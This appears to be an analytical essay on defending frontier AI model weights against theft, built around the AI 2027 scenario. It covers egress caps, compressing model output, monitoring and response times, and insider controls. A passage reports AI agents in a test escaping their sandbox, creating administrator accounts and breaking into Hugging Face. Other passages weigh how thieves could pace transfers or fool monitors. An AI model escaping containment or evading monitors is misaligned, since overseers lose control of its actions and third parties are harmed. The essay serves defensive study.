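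Greenblatt argued that the total amount of text generated by a company's best model might be surprisingly small. If a company expected the model to generate vastly more text than it was trained on, the company would probably do better to spend more on training and get a stronger model. So the output should be at most ten or a hundred times the amount of training text, and possibly less than that amount. The amount of training text depends on the model's size. The Chinchilla scaling rule, which describes how to get the most capable model from a given training budget, calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

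For a model with three trillion parameters, that means 60 trillion tokens of training text. If the model later writes the same amount, its output at two bytes per token would be 120 TB, or 40 times the size of the weights at 8 bits per parameter. Greenblatt thought it plausible, though very uncertain, that compression could shrink the text about a hundredfold, to 0.1 bits per token. The lifetime output would then be 0.75 TB, a quarter of the size of the weights.

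The proposal keeps the weights in an inner data center and puts the machines that deal with customers in an outer one. Customers' prompts travel inward, so they don't count against the outbound limit. This helps because models probably take in far more tokens than they produce. Several independent devices count all outbound traffic, and ideally the cable itself can carry data only at a modest rate. The physical limit is useful because an intruder who controls a server can probably change any limit set on that server.

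Greenblatt gave the scheme about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that attackers would have to get past the data center's physical security to take the weights, and about a 60% chance that compressing and restricting output would at least be a useful line of defense. Greenblatt isn't a security specialist and gave these as rough guesses. Greenblatt also acknowledged that hackers could run the model inside the data center for their own purposes instead of stealing the weights. Greenblatt considered that much less bad than theft, but a cap on output does little to prevent it.

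### The floor set by customers

A company can't cap outbound traffic below the amount of data its customers need to receive. Rinberg estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day. A cap at that level would delay the theft of a model of about 1 TB by only one day, and the theft of the scene's 3 TB file by three days.

The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or a trillion a day. Rinberg assumed two bytes per token, counted half of the tokens as output, and guessed that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. Rinberg mistakenly wrote that a trillion tokens at two bytes each make 500 GB. They make 2 TB, so the stated inputs give OpenAI about 4 TB of output a day. But half is probably too high a share for output. A reader who looked at OpenRouter's numbers suggested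 about 10%, which lowers the total to 0.8 TB. So 1 TB is a reasonable order of magnitude, partly by luck.

This output leaves from several data centers. If ten of them shared 1 TB a day equally, each would need to send only 100 GB, and the company could lower the cap at each site to match. The lower cap helps against a thief who has broken into one site. It helps less against a thief who has broken into all ten, because every site that runs the model holds a full copy of the weights and the combined limit is still 1 TB a day.

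The same reader also made a separate estimate for Google, which processed about a quadrillion tokens in July 2025. If a tenth of these were output, Google sent out about 7 TB a day, or 700 GB per site if it had ten sites. Its volume had doubled in the previous two months. Eight more months at that rate would multiply it by 16, to about 11 TB per site a day, though growth may well have slowed. The reader settled on 1 to 10 TB per data center per day, for models whose weights also take up 1 to 10 TB, and Rinberg largely agreed.

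These guesses put the floor for a single site anywhere from 100 GB to 10 TB a day. A thief would need a month to copy the scene's checkpoint under a cap of 100 GB a day, but only about seven hours under a cap of 10 TB a day.

Another reader objected that a thief couldn't use the whole allowance, because somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed and suggested scaling the time to match the share a thief could use. With only a tenth of the allowance, a thief would need ten times as long, or 30 days to copy 3 TB under a cap of 1 TB a day. However, a company has to set its cap above its average traffic to handle busy periods, and a thief can send data within that margin without displacing customer traffic, so the margin matters as much as the floor. Rinberg guessed that the margin would leave the estimates within the same order of magnitude.

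### Compressing text so that the cap can fall

The company could lower the cap without cutting off any customers if their text took up less space when it left the protected network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such text can be compressed. Two of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic.

The first method reproduces the text exactly. A language model predicts each next token, and the compression program uses very few bits for tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. The receiver can restore the text by running an identical model, which makes the same predictions. This can be a small model that the company doesn't mind losing, as Greenblatt had proposed.

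The researchers tested the method on real conversations between people and chatbots. With a small general-purpose model, it compressed the text to 18% of its original size. Versions of the model adapted to particular topics, such as programming or fiction, brought the figure down to 9%, or 10% when software had to pick the version from the customer's prompt alone. On the same measure, gzip, an ordinary compression program, reduced text only to 77%.

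Their second method has the large model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the text to 3.9% of its original size, compared with 7.3% without the rewriting. The next table applies these ratios to a company that sends out 1 TB of text a day and sets its cap exactly at the compressed volume.

| How the text leaves | Data per day | 3 TB | 10 TB |
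|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 TB | 3 days | 10 days |
| Exact compression, general model | 180 GB | 17 days | 56 days |
| Exact compression, models adapted by topic | 100 GB | 30 days | 100 days |
| Brief rewrite, then compression | 39 GB | 77 days | 256 days |

A third method reduces the data much further. A small model outside the protected network drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about what might be wrong with it. The large model inside answers them, and the small one revises its draft. Only the ten answers have to cross the boundary, at one bit each, because the large model can work out the questions itself. That is between 0.06% and 0.4% of the data in a full response. Rinberg calculated that the method could stretch the theft of a 1 TB model to 250 days if it worked every time.

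This method doesn't always work. Of the problems that the small model initially got wrong and the large one got right, the small model solved 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones after the ten questions. These success rates would not satisfy a customer who pays for the large model. On the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement there came from checking its work rather than from the large model's knowledge. The researchers suggest using one of the other methods when this one fails, which would considerably raise the average amount of data.

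Exact compression is closer to practical use, but it has drawbacks too. The sender and receiver must both run a model on all the text, and their predictions must match exactly, which is difficult because AI systems often produce slightly different numbers from the same input. The measurements also cover only text. A company that sells images, audio or video has much larger output, and these methods don't apply to that output.

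Tenfold compression is well short of the hundredfold that Greenblatt had considered plausible. At 1 TB a day, a company sends out about 180 TB in six months. A tenfold reduction leaves 18 TB, six times the size of the scene's checkpoint. So with the exact methods tested so far, a company that serves the public on this scale could delay a theft by weeks or months, but it couldn't keep its total output below the size of the weights. (Greenblatt had hoped to train the large model to write text that the small one could predict easily, and that might close some of the gap.)

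Thieves can also compress the weights. Brown and Mazeika (2025), in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, estimate that attackers could shrink weights up to sixteenfold with little loss. That would cut a 100-day theft to about six days. Weights already stored at 4 bits per parameter presumably have less room to shrink, but a defender who plans around their full size could still overestimate how long a theft would take.

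### Models that only employees use

If nobody outside the company uses a model, there is no customer output to set the floor. Agent-2 is one such model, and real companies have them too. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than its best existing models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). More often, a model is internal only temporarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes how the company deployed its frontier models internally before releasing them. During that period, it could in principle cap outbound traffic much more tightly than after release.

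Restricting who may use a model doesn't always allow a tighter cap on outbound traffic. Anthropic offers its Mythos 5 model by invitation only, but the publicly available Fable 5 has identical weights and stronger safeguards, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's second such report. A cap on the servers that run those weights has to leave room for Fable 5's customers.

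Rinberg also roughly estimates how much model output employees need. About 20 colleagues in AI safety, who used models both directly and through coding agents, together received around 5 GB of output in a week, or 0.7 GB a day. At the same rate per person, the 2,000 OpenBrain employees in Dean's estimate would need 70 GB a day. With a cap at that level, stealing a 3 TB file would take 43 days, and a 10 TB file nearly five months.

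OpenBrain would probably need more than that, since in the story Agent-2 does much of the research. Thousands of copies working around the clock write far more text than 20 people would request. But most of it doesn't have to leave the building. Greenblatt suggested placing the researchers' servers next to the ones that hold the weights and limiting what leaves both. Experiments, intermediate reasoning and discarded drafts could then stay inside, and only the results would count against the cap.

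The harder problem is that research involves moving large files, including the weights. A company that trains a model in one place and runs it in another has to copy several terabytes between them. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so copies of the weights had to reach each one. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, one legitimate copy of a 3 TB checkpoint would take a month. The company therefore needs an exception or a separate route, and whoever controls it can get around the cap. Greenblatt proposed carrying finished weights from the training site to the inference site by hand. That might work for a model that changes every few months, but OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day.

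Anthropic's plans show that isolation is difficult for research. In May 2026 the company was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to find out how much productivity it would lose, according to its public safety roadmap. It had put less effort into the matching physical security. It planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future" but gave no timeline for research as a whole. Inference is easier to isolate because its traffic is mostly text in and text out.

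### What the laboratories disclose

Anthropic has written more about egress caps than OpenAI has. It announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block a transfer that uses an abnormal amount of bandwidth. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security measures, most of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. The company considered the egress controls more unusual and called them experimental.

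Anthropic expected that "over time" the limits would become low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. It didn't say they were that low already. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. Its announcement noted that the work had already had a side benefit, because the company had to find out where its data was going before it could restrict outgoing traffic.

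In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic no longer calls its egress controls "preliminary." It lists them first among ten notable measures and says that they make copying "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Anthropic repeats that wording in its April risk report on Mythos Preview and again gives no figure for the limit. The August report also lists egress limits among ten measures. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps.

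All of these documents exclude the kind of attacker in AI 2027. The protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. They don't cover states that target the company specifically or sophisticated insiders, which by Anthropic's definition include anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights. In August Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. A bandwidth limit would slow a state's spies as much as criminals if it held, but Anthropic offers no assurance that it would hold against a state.

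OpenAI has reportedly adopted a "deny-by-default" internet policy, under which employees need explicit approval before they open an external connection. The Financial Times reported on the company's new security measures in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Unlike a cap, such a policy controls which connections can exist, and an approved connection might still carry any amount of data. If OpenBrain had strictly enforced one, the thieves would have had to find or create an approved route before sending anything to their first relay.

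Neither company has published the most important number, the cap itself, or said how far above normal traffic it sits, whether it applies to each site or to all of them together, or which transfers are exempt. Secrecy makes sense, since a thief who knew the limit could plan around it. But without these details, nobody outside the companies can work out whether copying a current model would take hours or months. The disclosures do make it less likely that a leading company has no limits at all, which seems to be OpenBrain's situation in February 2027.

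### Agent-3 and the chance of a second theft

AI 2027 accepts that a cap works. A footnote estimates that once OpenBrain has closed many of its fast connections, thieves would need more than three months to copy Agent-3. Copying Agent-3's 10 TB over 90 days would take 111 GB a day, or about 10 Mb/s. Sending 1 TB of customer text a day would take a similar amount, 100 GB, after lossless compression, so a cap this tight isn't obviously impractical even for a company that serves the public.

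The footnote describes the change as relatively quick and says that it slows OpenBrain's progress only a little. That makes the earlier theft harder to explain. At 111 GB a day, copying out the 3 TB checkpoint of Agent-2 would have taken 27 days, so the scene depends on OpenBrain having put off an easy and effective defense. Companies do put off such defenses, and Anthropic's experience suggests that finding out where all the data goes is slow work. But the footnote may also underestimate how long the change would take and how much it would slow a company whose research relies on moving large files.

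The cap in AI 2027 doesn't guarantee that OpenBrain can stop a top-priority state operation (OC5), which China could mount. US intelligence agencies rely on inspections of the data centers and on their own spies to warn them if China prepares one.

The story gives China a determined and well-funded intelligence service, insiders who know OpenBrain's infrastructure, and a good understanding of how the models were built. On LessWrong, a user called lc thought it naive to suppose that such an attacker could steal weights only once or twice. The comment also raised distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A cap on outbound traffic offers little protection against distillation, because it has to let the model's answers through.

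Dean agreed that China could very plausibly steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well and said the choice to stop at Agent-2 had been a toss-up. Dean remembered two main reasons for it. First, OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. Second, China stays only two to three months behind through 2027, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the higher cost.

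Greenblatt defended the story's logic, pointing out that OpenBrain builds only three main models before December 2027, when its security becomes very good. Two thefts would already mean losing two of the three. AI also advances so fast in the story that there is time for only a few operations lasting a month or more. Greenblatt still expected at least one more theft, because of smaller models and better compression.

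Dean's argument about cost is weaker than the argument about time. Three months is a long lead when AI improves as fast as it does in the story, so China would have strong reasons to try again. The argument about time holds only if the thief has to move close to 10 TB. If 1 TB were enough, the transfer under Agent-3's cap would take nine days.

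## Whether monitoring would stop the transfer in time

OpenBrain has no strict egress cap in February 2027, so once the weights start to leave, its remaining defense is to notice the transfer and cut it off. The stolen pieces are encrypted, but a network monitor can flag a suspicious transfer without reading its contents. It records how much data leaves each machine, where the data goes and when, and compares this with that machine's normal traffic.

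In *M-Trends 2026*, Jurgen Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, advises companies to rely more on comparing activity with an established baseline (Kutscher, 2026). Attackers change their tools and internet addresses so quickly that lists of known threats soon go out of date, but an unusual bulk request for data still stands out against the baseline.

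Whether monitoring would flag the transfer in *AI 2027* depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. The attackers set each server's speed to suit the data center's capacity, but capacity is a poor guide to normal traffic. Rinberg's figures imply that OpenBrain's researchers would receive 70 GB of text a day, an average of only 0.8 MB/s. A single server sending at 1 GB/s would transmit at more than a thousand times that rate.

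How visible the theft would be depends on where OpenBrain measures outgoing traffic. The transfer would cause an enormous jump in traffic from the servers holding the weights, but it might not stand out in the whole data center's traffic if researchers there often send large files elsewhere.

Detecting a transfer doesn't stop it, however. Some monitoring only records what happened so that investigators can reconstruct it later, and a company with excellent records can still lose the file. Alerting notifies a person or another AI system that something looks wrong. Automatic blocking cuts the connection without waiting for anyone to decide.

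Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries. In many of them, the evidence was in the logs during the attack, but defenders had to piece it together from several disconnected sources and lost time in the first minutes. Many organizations run 50 or more security products, which makes it harder to put the evidence together.

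### The race between transfer and response

The theft succeeds if the transfer ends before the stopping time. The stopping time includes the delay before an alert, the time people need to decide what to do, and the time the block takes to work. If someone stops the transfer early, the thief keeps whatever has already left:

**share of the file copied = transfer rate × stopping time ÷ file size**

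The table applies this to the scene's 3 TB checkpoint. The last column shows the slowest steady rate that would finish the transfer within two hours.

| Stopping time | 25 GB/s (all servers at once) | 1 GB/s (servers taking turns) | 0.42 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 minute | 50% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 20% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 60% | 25% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 50% |

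At 25 GB/s, transferring the whole file takes two minutes. Early in the morning, someone would have to see the alert, rule out a false alarm and cut the link in that time. Only automatic blocking is likely to be fast enough. A system that blocked the transfer within ten seconds would lose at most 250 GB, about 8% of the file.

At 1 GB/s, the transfer takes 50 minutes, and people have a realistic chance to intervene. If they halt it after 30 minutes, the thief has 1.8 TB, or 60% of the 3 TB file. With a 10 TB checkpoint, the thief would have only 18% by then.

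The attackers therefore face a trade-off that *AI 2027* doesn't state explicitly. Sending everything at once leaves people almost no time to react, but it causes the largest departure from normal traffic. Taking turns reduces that departure but leaves nearly an hour in which somebody could stop the transfer.

Defenders also have time before the transfer begins, since any of the attackers' earlier steps might trigger an alert. Even a minor alert can be urgent. In the criminal attacks Mandiant investigated, one group often broke in and handed its access to another, and the median time between break-in and handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) advises companies to stop an intrusion while it still involves a single system. This would be harder than usual at OpenBrain, because an insider's legitimate credentials could make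 the early steps look like ordinary administration.

### What an incomplete copy is worth

A partial copy of the checkpoint would not run properly as it stands. If the file is in 25 equal pieces and the servers take turns sending them, a halt after 30 minutes leaves the thief with 15 complete pieces, or 60% of the file. If the servers all send at once and are blocked after a minute, the thief has the first half of every piece. A model passes each token through all its layers in order, so a gap in one layer spoils the input to every later layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router would also keep sending tokens to experts that the thief doesn't have.

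An incomplete copy could still have some value. A thief who knew the architecture could try to train replacements for the missing weights, starting from the stolen ones. This might take far less computing power than training a model from scratch if only one of the 25 pieces were missing, but the savings would probably be much smaller if ten were, and DeepCent is already short of computing power.

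The thief could also come back for the rest, but by then OpenBrain would be alert, and its daily updates would have changed the weights. Pieces from versions a day apart might still work together, but after months of further training they probably wouldn't.

All this is inferred from how models work, and the actual cost of repairing a damaged frontier model could be quite different. Still, it suggests that blocking a transfer late is much better than not blocking it at all. A company that notices a transfer halfway through should still hurry to stop it, because the last pieces may be worth more to the thief than the first ones.

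### The alarm in the scene

A large company would normally have several monitoring systems with different jobs, so Agent-1 could have raised the alarm even if the thieves had fooled or disabled the live monitoring. That would be hard to explain if OpenBrain had a single monitor that both detected and blocked transfers.

The attackers might defeat the system that inspects traffic in real time, and Agent-1 might find the anomaly in records from other equipment. The alarm could then come minutes or hours after the last piece of the weights has left. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether the transfer is still running when Agent-1 detects it, so this possibility is consistent with the scene.

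Agent-1 may instead catch the transfer in progress but have no power to end it. Its alert reaches the White House, but nobody in the passage cuts a connection. That is understandable if all 25 servers are sending at once, because the transfer then takes two minutes, hardly enough time to reach an executive. If the servers are taking turns, OpenBrain has most of an hour, and the theft succeeds because the company responds badly.

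So the scene is consistent only if OpenBrain has not authorized a fast AI monitor to interrupt a suspicious transfer. A company could have ordinary reasons to withhold that authority. An automatic system with a low threshold would sometimes cut off legitimate transfers of large files, perhaps across a whole data center, and staff would press for a higher threshold or for exceptions.

A less disruptive system could slow a suspicious transfer until a person approved it. At 10 megabytes per second, 3 TB would take about three and a half days. That would give people time to investigate, though a false alarm would delay researchers somewhat. This works only if the attackers don't control the equipment that limits the speed.

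Disabling the monitoring could also expose the attackers. Mandiant advises companies to send logs to a central store immediately, so that intruders can't erase them on a machine they have taken over, and to raise an alert whenever logging stops unexpectedly. If OpenBrain followed this advice, switching off live monitoring would set off an alarm, possibly before any weights had left. The scene is easier to believe if the attackers fool the monitoring instead of disabling it.

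### How long companies take to notice intruders

In the fastest break-ins that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds*. Palo Alto Networks attributes the speed partly to attackers' use of AI.

These times make the scene's two hours look less extreme. But they come from the quickest attacks, and a typical one takes longer. They also don't show how much data the attackers took. A thief can copy a folder of documents in seconds, so a 72-minute theft may have involved far less data than a model checkpoint. The thieves in *AI 2027* do have the advantage of administrator credentials and years of knowledge of OpenBrain's systems.

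Sean Malone, the security chief of the company BeyondTrust, drew a practical conclusion in SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*. When a theft can take about an hour, defenders have no time to pass an alert between teams or leave it in a queue, and they need controls that contain an attack quickly. (Palo Alto Networks and BeyondTrust both sell security products, so they have an interest in stressing how fast attackers are. The arithmetic supports Malone all the same.)

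Detection is usually much slower. The standard measure is dwell time, the time from an intruder's first access to detection. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage cases was 122 days.

Organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the investigations. An outside party notified them in 34%, and in the remaining 14% the attackers announced themselves, as extortionists do. According to a summary of the report on longform.social, intruders went undetected for a median of nine days when the organization found the intrusion itself and 25 days when outsiders did.

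Fourteen days isn't an estimate of OpenBrain's stopping time, because dwell time starts when an intruder gets in and stopping time starts when the weights begin to leave. A spy who quietly reads documents also produces far less traffic than someone copying 3 TB. Mandiant mainly sees cases that need investigators, which are unlikely to include attacks that an automatic system ends in seconds. A leading AI company should do better than the median, perhaps by a wide margin.

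Monitoring would have to detect the theft in far less than 14 days to stop the transfer in the scene. Even a hundredth of that time is almost three and a half hours, long enough to copy the checkpoint four times at 1 GB/s. Detection within days helps only if something else slows the transfer. Under an egress cap of 100 GB a day, for example, a thief stopped on day 14 would have 47% of the file.

The figures fit better with *AI 2027*'s assumption that Chinese intelligence has been inside OpenBrain for years. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back into a network, went undetected for 393 days on average. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they may have no record of how it got in.

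### OpenAI's alerts in the summer of 2026

An incident at OpenAI shows that an effective response can come long after an alert. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The agents were trying to do well on the test, and this was not weight theft. But OpenAI's later technical report gives dates for what its staff noticed and what they did about it.

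| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it |
| July 5 | A second alert reveals that agents have taken over an internal software service; OpenAI takes it offline the same day |
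| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A third alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and notifies Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

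OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. The alert that led OpenAI to discover it came eight days after the break-in began and six days after it ended. That alert was about different activity, inside OpenAI's own systems.

The company had earlier opportunities to act. Responders traced the June 27 alert to its source, but staff let the test continue. The leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know what the internal team had seen in May, and they missed the significance of the agents' communication. Fifty-five days passed between that first observation in May and the day OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face. A weight theft as fast as the one in the scene would have been over long before people had pooled what they knew.

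Shutting everything down took days after the third alert. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created in the first hours of July 20. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that all work involving the main family of models had been shut down, but it later found another checkpoint from that family and shut it down on July 29.

These delays probably overstate how long OpenAI would take to stop a weight transfer. The agents were working in a test environment, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company hadn't applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to those tests. A company would presumably watch the servers that hold its weights more closely than a test environment. Cutting one connection is also much simpler than tracing thousands of actions by many agents.

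Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner but also needed time to end it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an AI system that sorts security signals connected several of them and flagged the break-in. Other AI models then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

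Two days is about 58 times as long as a 50-minute transfer. The comparison is loose because removing an intruder from several groups of servers is a bigger job than blocking a transfer, but it shows that noticing an attack is different from stopping it. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

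### A 30-minute limit on uncertainty

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18 after the incident, describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it processes. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look for such things as unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system flags concerning activity.

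If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, before this rule existed, the test continued after an alert.

At 1 GB/s, the limits might narrowly fail to stop the transfer in time. If the alert were immediate and the pause came 30 minutes later, the thief would get 60% of the file, as the table shows. If the alert came 20 minutes into the transfer and checking took another 30, the transfer would finish just as the pause began. If both steps took their full half hour, it would finish ten minutes before the pause. At 25 GB/s, it would finish before most responders had opened the alert.

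OpenAI's rule covers the activity of AI models that use tools, mainly during training and testing, and doesn't set a limit for suspicious network traffic in general. A human thief with an administrator's credentials might never trigger these detectors. The rule is still a sign of how quickly a leading company thinks its staff can make a serious decision. Half an hour is an ambitious target, given that the July investigation took days.

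OpenAI has also reported that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, early enough to prevent the intrusion if the team had acted on the alert. But the company made this assessment after studying the incident, and an unfamiliar attack could be harder to catch. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that an outside test in the summer of 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

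The company eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. A similar system for outbound traffic could in principle stop even the two-minute version of the theft if it measured traffic close to the weights and reacted within seconds. But an attacker with enough administrative access might be able to turn it off first.

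## What an insider's credentials can open

Whether attackers can turn off a company's alarms depends on whose access they have. *AI 2027* gives the thieves one insider with administrator credentials for servers that run Agent-2. The thieves have to reach those servers, read the weights, send data out of the data center and silence the alarms. At a small startup, one engineer might be able to do all of this. A larger company usually divides these powers among different people, and the credentials in the scene would provide only access to the servers.

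In the scene, the attackers extract keys from the hardware to read the weights. It is less clear how they get past the network controls and the alarms. An administrator of model servers wouldn't normally also control the firewall or the security team's logs. Either OpenBrain has given one person far too much power, or Chinese intelligence has other helpers or other ways into the company's systems. Years of infiltration make other helpers plausible, but then the operation needs more than the one insider in the scene.

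### Dividing an administrator's powers

Anthropic described its version of two-party authorization in May 2025. An employee who needs access to model weights must prove their identity with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These rules make a thief who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights, and they leave the security team with fewer events to watch.

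Companies also separate duties, so that the people who run the models don't control the network or the monitoring. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that handles weights and security, and assigns the most critical code to particular teams. To open a new route out of such a network, an administrator would have to get the change past the colleagues responsible for it.

An approved-software list limits employees' computers to programs the company has cleared. Anthropic expects its list, together with other protective software, to block less sophisticated malware.

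How much these measures help depends on whether the insider is willing, coerced or unwitting. For example, a thief may have taken over an unwitting insider's laptop or stolen their password.

| Measure | Willing insider | Coerced insider | Unwitting insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party authorization | Must deceive or recruit a colleague | Can't deliver the weights alone, so threats achieve less | The thief must also convince a colleague, who may check with the real employee |
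| Separated duties | Can misuse only one part of the system | Spies need leverage over people in several teams | A stolen account opens only one part of the system |
| Approved-software lists | Little effect, since an administrator's normal tools are approved | Little effect, for the same reason | Can stop malware from taking over a laptop |

Most of the other controls that Anthropic listed in February 2026 also work best against stolen credentials. Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Privileged cloud accounts have to authenticate again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations even if the credentials are valid. A thief abroad with a stolen password would run into all of these. An administrator who had turned spy could pass every one from an office desk, authenticating once or twice more during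 the two hours. (A ban on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter would hinder a willing insider too.)

Two-party authorization can also leave a gap. It covers people who request access to the weights, but the servers that run a model use the weights constantly, without anyone approving each use. An administrator who can already log in to those servers might not need to request access. Anthropic hasn't made clear whether such a login counts as access to the weights, and it redacted part of its description of this control. In 2025 it also said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Such a gap is the most likely reason one person's credentials could get the thieves so far at OpenBrain.

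### The chance that a company employs a spy

Dean estimates that 0.5% to 1% of the staff with privileged access are compromised, meaning that they actively leak to the other side as spies or under coercion. If each of N people has the same independent chance q of being compromised, then:

**chance of at least one compromised person = 1 − (1 − q)^N**

The term (1 − q)^N is the chance that nobody is compromised. With 1,000 people and a 0.5% chance that each is compromised, it is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 99.3%. The table also gives the chance that at least two are, which matters if a theft requires a second person's approval.

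| People | At least one, at 0.5% | At least one, at 1% | At least two, at 0.5% | At least two, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% | 9% | 26% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% | 26% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Dean puts the number of people with privileged access at OpenBrain at 2,000 at the end of 2026, up from 1,000 two years earlier. Groups that large would almost certainly include a spy at either rate. Whether a small group includes one depends heavily on the rate, and there is little evidence for any particular rate.

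Dean's starting rate comes from the Manhattan Project, and a poll offers a rough check on it. In January 2025, about ten participants in an AI security forecasting session considered a US government project with 200 top AI researchers, selected to keep out spies. They put the chance of at least one spy or coerced person at 51%, which by the formula implies a rate of about 0.36% per person. A rate below 0.5% makes sense for a carefully selected group, but ten people's guesses aren't conclusive. The same participants put the chance at 32% for an equivalent Chinese project.

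The formula also treats spies as randomly distributed. Intelligence services look for people with useful access, so the share of spies could be higher among server administrators than among researchers in general, though vetting may lower it. Spies may also recruit one another, which would make a company more likely to have either several spies or none than the formula implies.

### From a spy on the staff to a copy of the weights

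Dean's definition of privileged access concerns research secrets. It covers anyone authorized to see more than 10% of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. That threshold is 2 kilobytes, less than a page of text. A researcher could memorize that much and walk out with it, but a checkpoint is too large to memorize.

Dean separately assumed that around 1,000 employees of a leading company could interact with model weights in their daily research in December 2024. That is closer to what the scene requires, but interacting with weights may only mean starting a training run or testing a new checkpoint, without permission to copy the file elsewhere. A company can also let researchers use a model through software that doesn't expose the weights.

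Suppose, for illustration, that only 20 people administer the servers that run OpenBrain's best model. At Dean's 1% rate, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them is compromised. If a theft required two compromised administrators, the chance that the group included enough of them would be under 2%. But if any of the 2,000 privileged employees could approve a request, a two-person rule would add little protection against an organized spy ring, because the larger group almost certainly includes a second spy. A company therefore has to restrict who may approve access as well as who may request it.

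A busy approver who isn't a spy may still accept a false reason from a colleague they have trusted for years. With 20 administrators who approve one another's requests, the risk of a spy gaining access is probably between 2% and 18%.

Dean expects that after the theft, OpenBrain will cut the number of people with privileged access to 300 by April 2027 and 100 by December, and that the last spy will lose access late that year. If each person had a 0.5% chance of being a spy, a group of 100 would still have a 39% chance of containing at least one, and a 61% chance of containing none, as Dean forecasts.

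### Linwei Ding at Google

A case at Google suggests how long an insider can go unnoticed. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software that helps AI chips run efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account on May 21, 2022, and continued until May 2, 2023. Google discovered the uploads around December 29, 2023, about 19 months after the first and nearly eight months after the last.

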